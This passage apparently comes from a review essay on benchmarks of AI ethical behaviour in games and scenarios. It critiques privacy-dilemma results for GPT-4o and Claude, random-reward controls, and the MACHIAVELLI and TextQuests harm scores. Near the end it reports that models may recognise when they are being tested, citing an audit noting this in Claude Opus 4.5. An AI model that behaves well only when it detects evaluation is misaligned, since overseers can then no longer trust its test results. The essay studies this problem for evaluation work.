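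The danger may have been smaller than the models' reactions suggest. In one example from Backmann and colleagues, a company that pays its full share of 93 keeps at least 46.5 even if its competitor pays nothing. The required amounts changed from month to month, so some rounds may have been riskier. In the same game, both models kept reporting their earnings honestly to a cooperative partner despite the rule.

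The study also varies how many users a company gives up by respecting privacy, which Backmann and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose 88 users are looking for a service. If both companies respect privacy, each gets 44. If only one violates it, that company gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both violate it, each gets 30. A company that respects privacy therefore gives up 22 users when its competitor also respects it, but only 8 when its competitor violates it. Without the bankruptcy rule, GPT-4o respected privacy 40% of the time against the respectful competitor and 75% against the violating one, as one would expect from a model that responds to the number of users at stake. Claude's figures were 100% and 25%, which look more like reciprocity.

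Averages can hide erratic behaviour. GPT-4o respected privacy in 40% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points across five runs. Both figures are possible only if it respected privacy in every round of two runs and in no round of the other three. A designer who read the 40% as a mild preference would misunderstand the risk.

Backmann and colleagues also paraphrased the prompts, which changed the morality score by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. But they tested just two models in two configurations, and in three of the four combinations the original score was already 100% or close to zero, where new wording is least likely to matter. The paraphrases also left the ethical option first in the prisoner's dilemma, so they didn't test for an order effect.

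A bankruptcy rule is either present or absent, so it can't show how strong the incentive must be before a model commits a violation. Researchers could measure this by gradually increasing the share of customers that a lone violator wins.

A model's behaviour in scenarios and its accuracy on moral questions can also change in opposite directions. Singh reports that moral training improved Gemma-2-27B's average score on 30 decision scenarios from 0.048 to 0.032 (lower is better), while its accuracy on ETHICS fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. The smaller Gemma-2-9B showed the reverse.

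### A control trained on random reward

Training changes a model even if the reward has no moral content. The model becomes more familiar with the task, and its choices may become more random or more uniform. This matters when interpreting results like those of Mujtaba and colleagues, in which an agent's total violations fell by a third even when their classifiers were pushing it toward violations.

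A random-reward control tests whether a drop in harm came from the moral signal or from side effects of adding rewards. The researcher trains a second agent with the same rewards shuffled among the actions, so they keep their size and frequency but no longer depend on conduct. If harm falls as much as it did with the real rewards, the moral signal wasn't responsible.

For CMPS, the equivalent control would be a classifier that flags commands at random, as often as the real one does. If it permanently flagged 12% of all commands, it might reduce harm by roughly 12%, before the agent found substitutes. CMPS reduced harm by 39%, so the moral content of its flags probably accounts for most of the reduction. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Ammanabrolu and colleagues report this control.

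### Do these benchmarks still separate current models?

*TextQuests* clearly separates only one model, Grok 4, from the rest. Without hints, harm scores in its main results range from 11.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 30.4 for Grok 4, but eight of the 12 models score between 15 and 20. Grok 4 also has the highest score with hints. Among the other 11 models, harm without hints doesn't predict harm with them (the correlation is about zero). Hints take a model into later scenes, which may partly explain the lack of correlation. Each model played each game only once with hints and once without, so small differences between scores mean little.

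In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a risk index that averages six tests, including MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from *TextQuests*. The other four measure different risks, such as overconfidence and helpfulness with dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average risk, 33.6 out of 100, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth. The newsletter doesn't list the separate scores, so the gap between the two models may not come from MACHIAVELLI or *TextQuests*.

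The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Recent Claude models scored near random in *porting machiavelli to inspect*, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but invalid answers may have affected those scores. The Center for AI Safety's values dashboard covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it records a model's stated preference between two things, not what the model does when the better choice requires giving something up.

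Strong models may have read solutions to old public benchmarks, such as Infocom's games from the 1980s, during training. They may also recognise when they are being tested. According to the newsletter, Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.5 noted that the model tended to do this. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, a low harm score is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.
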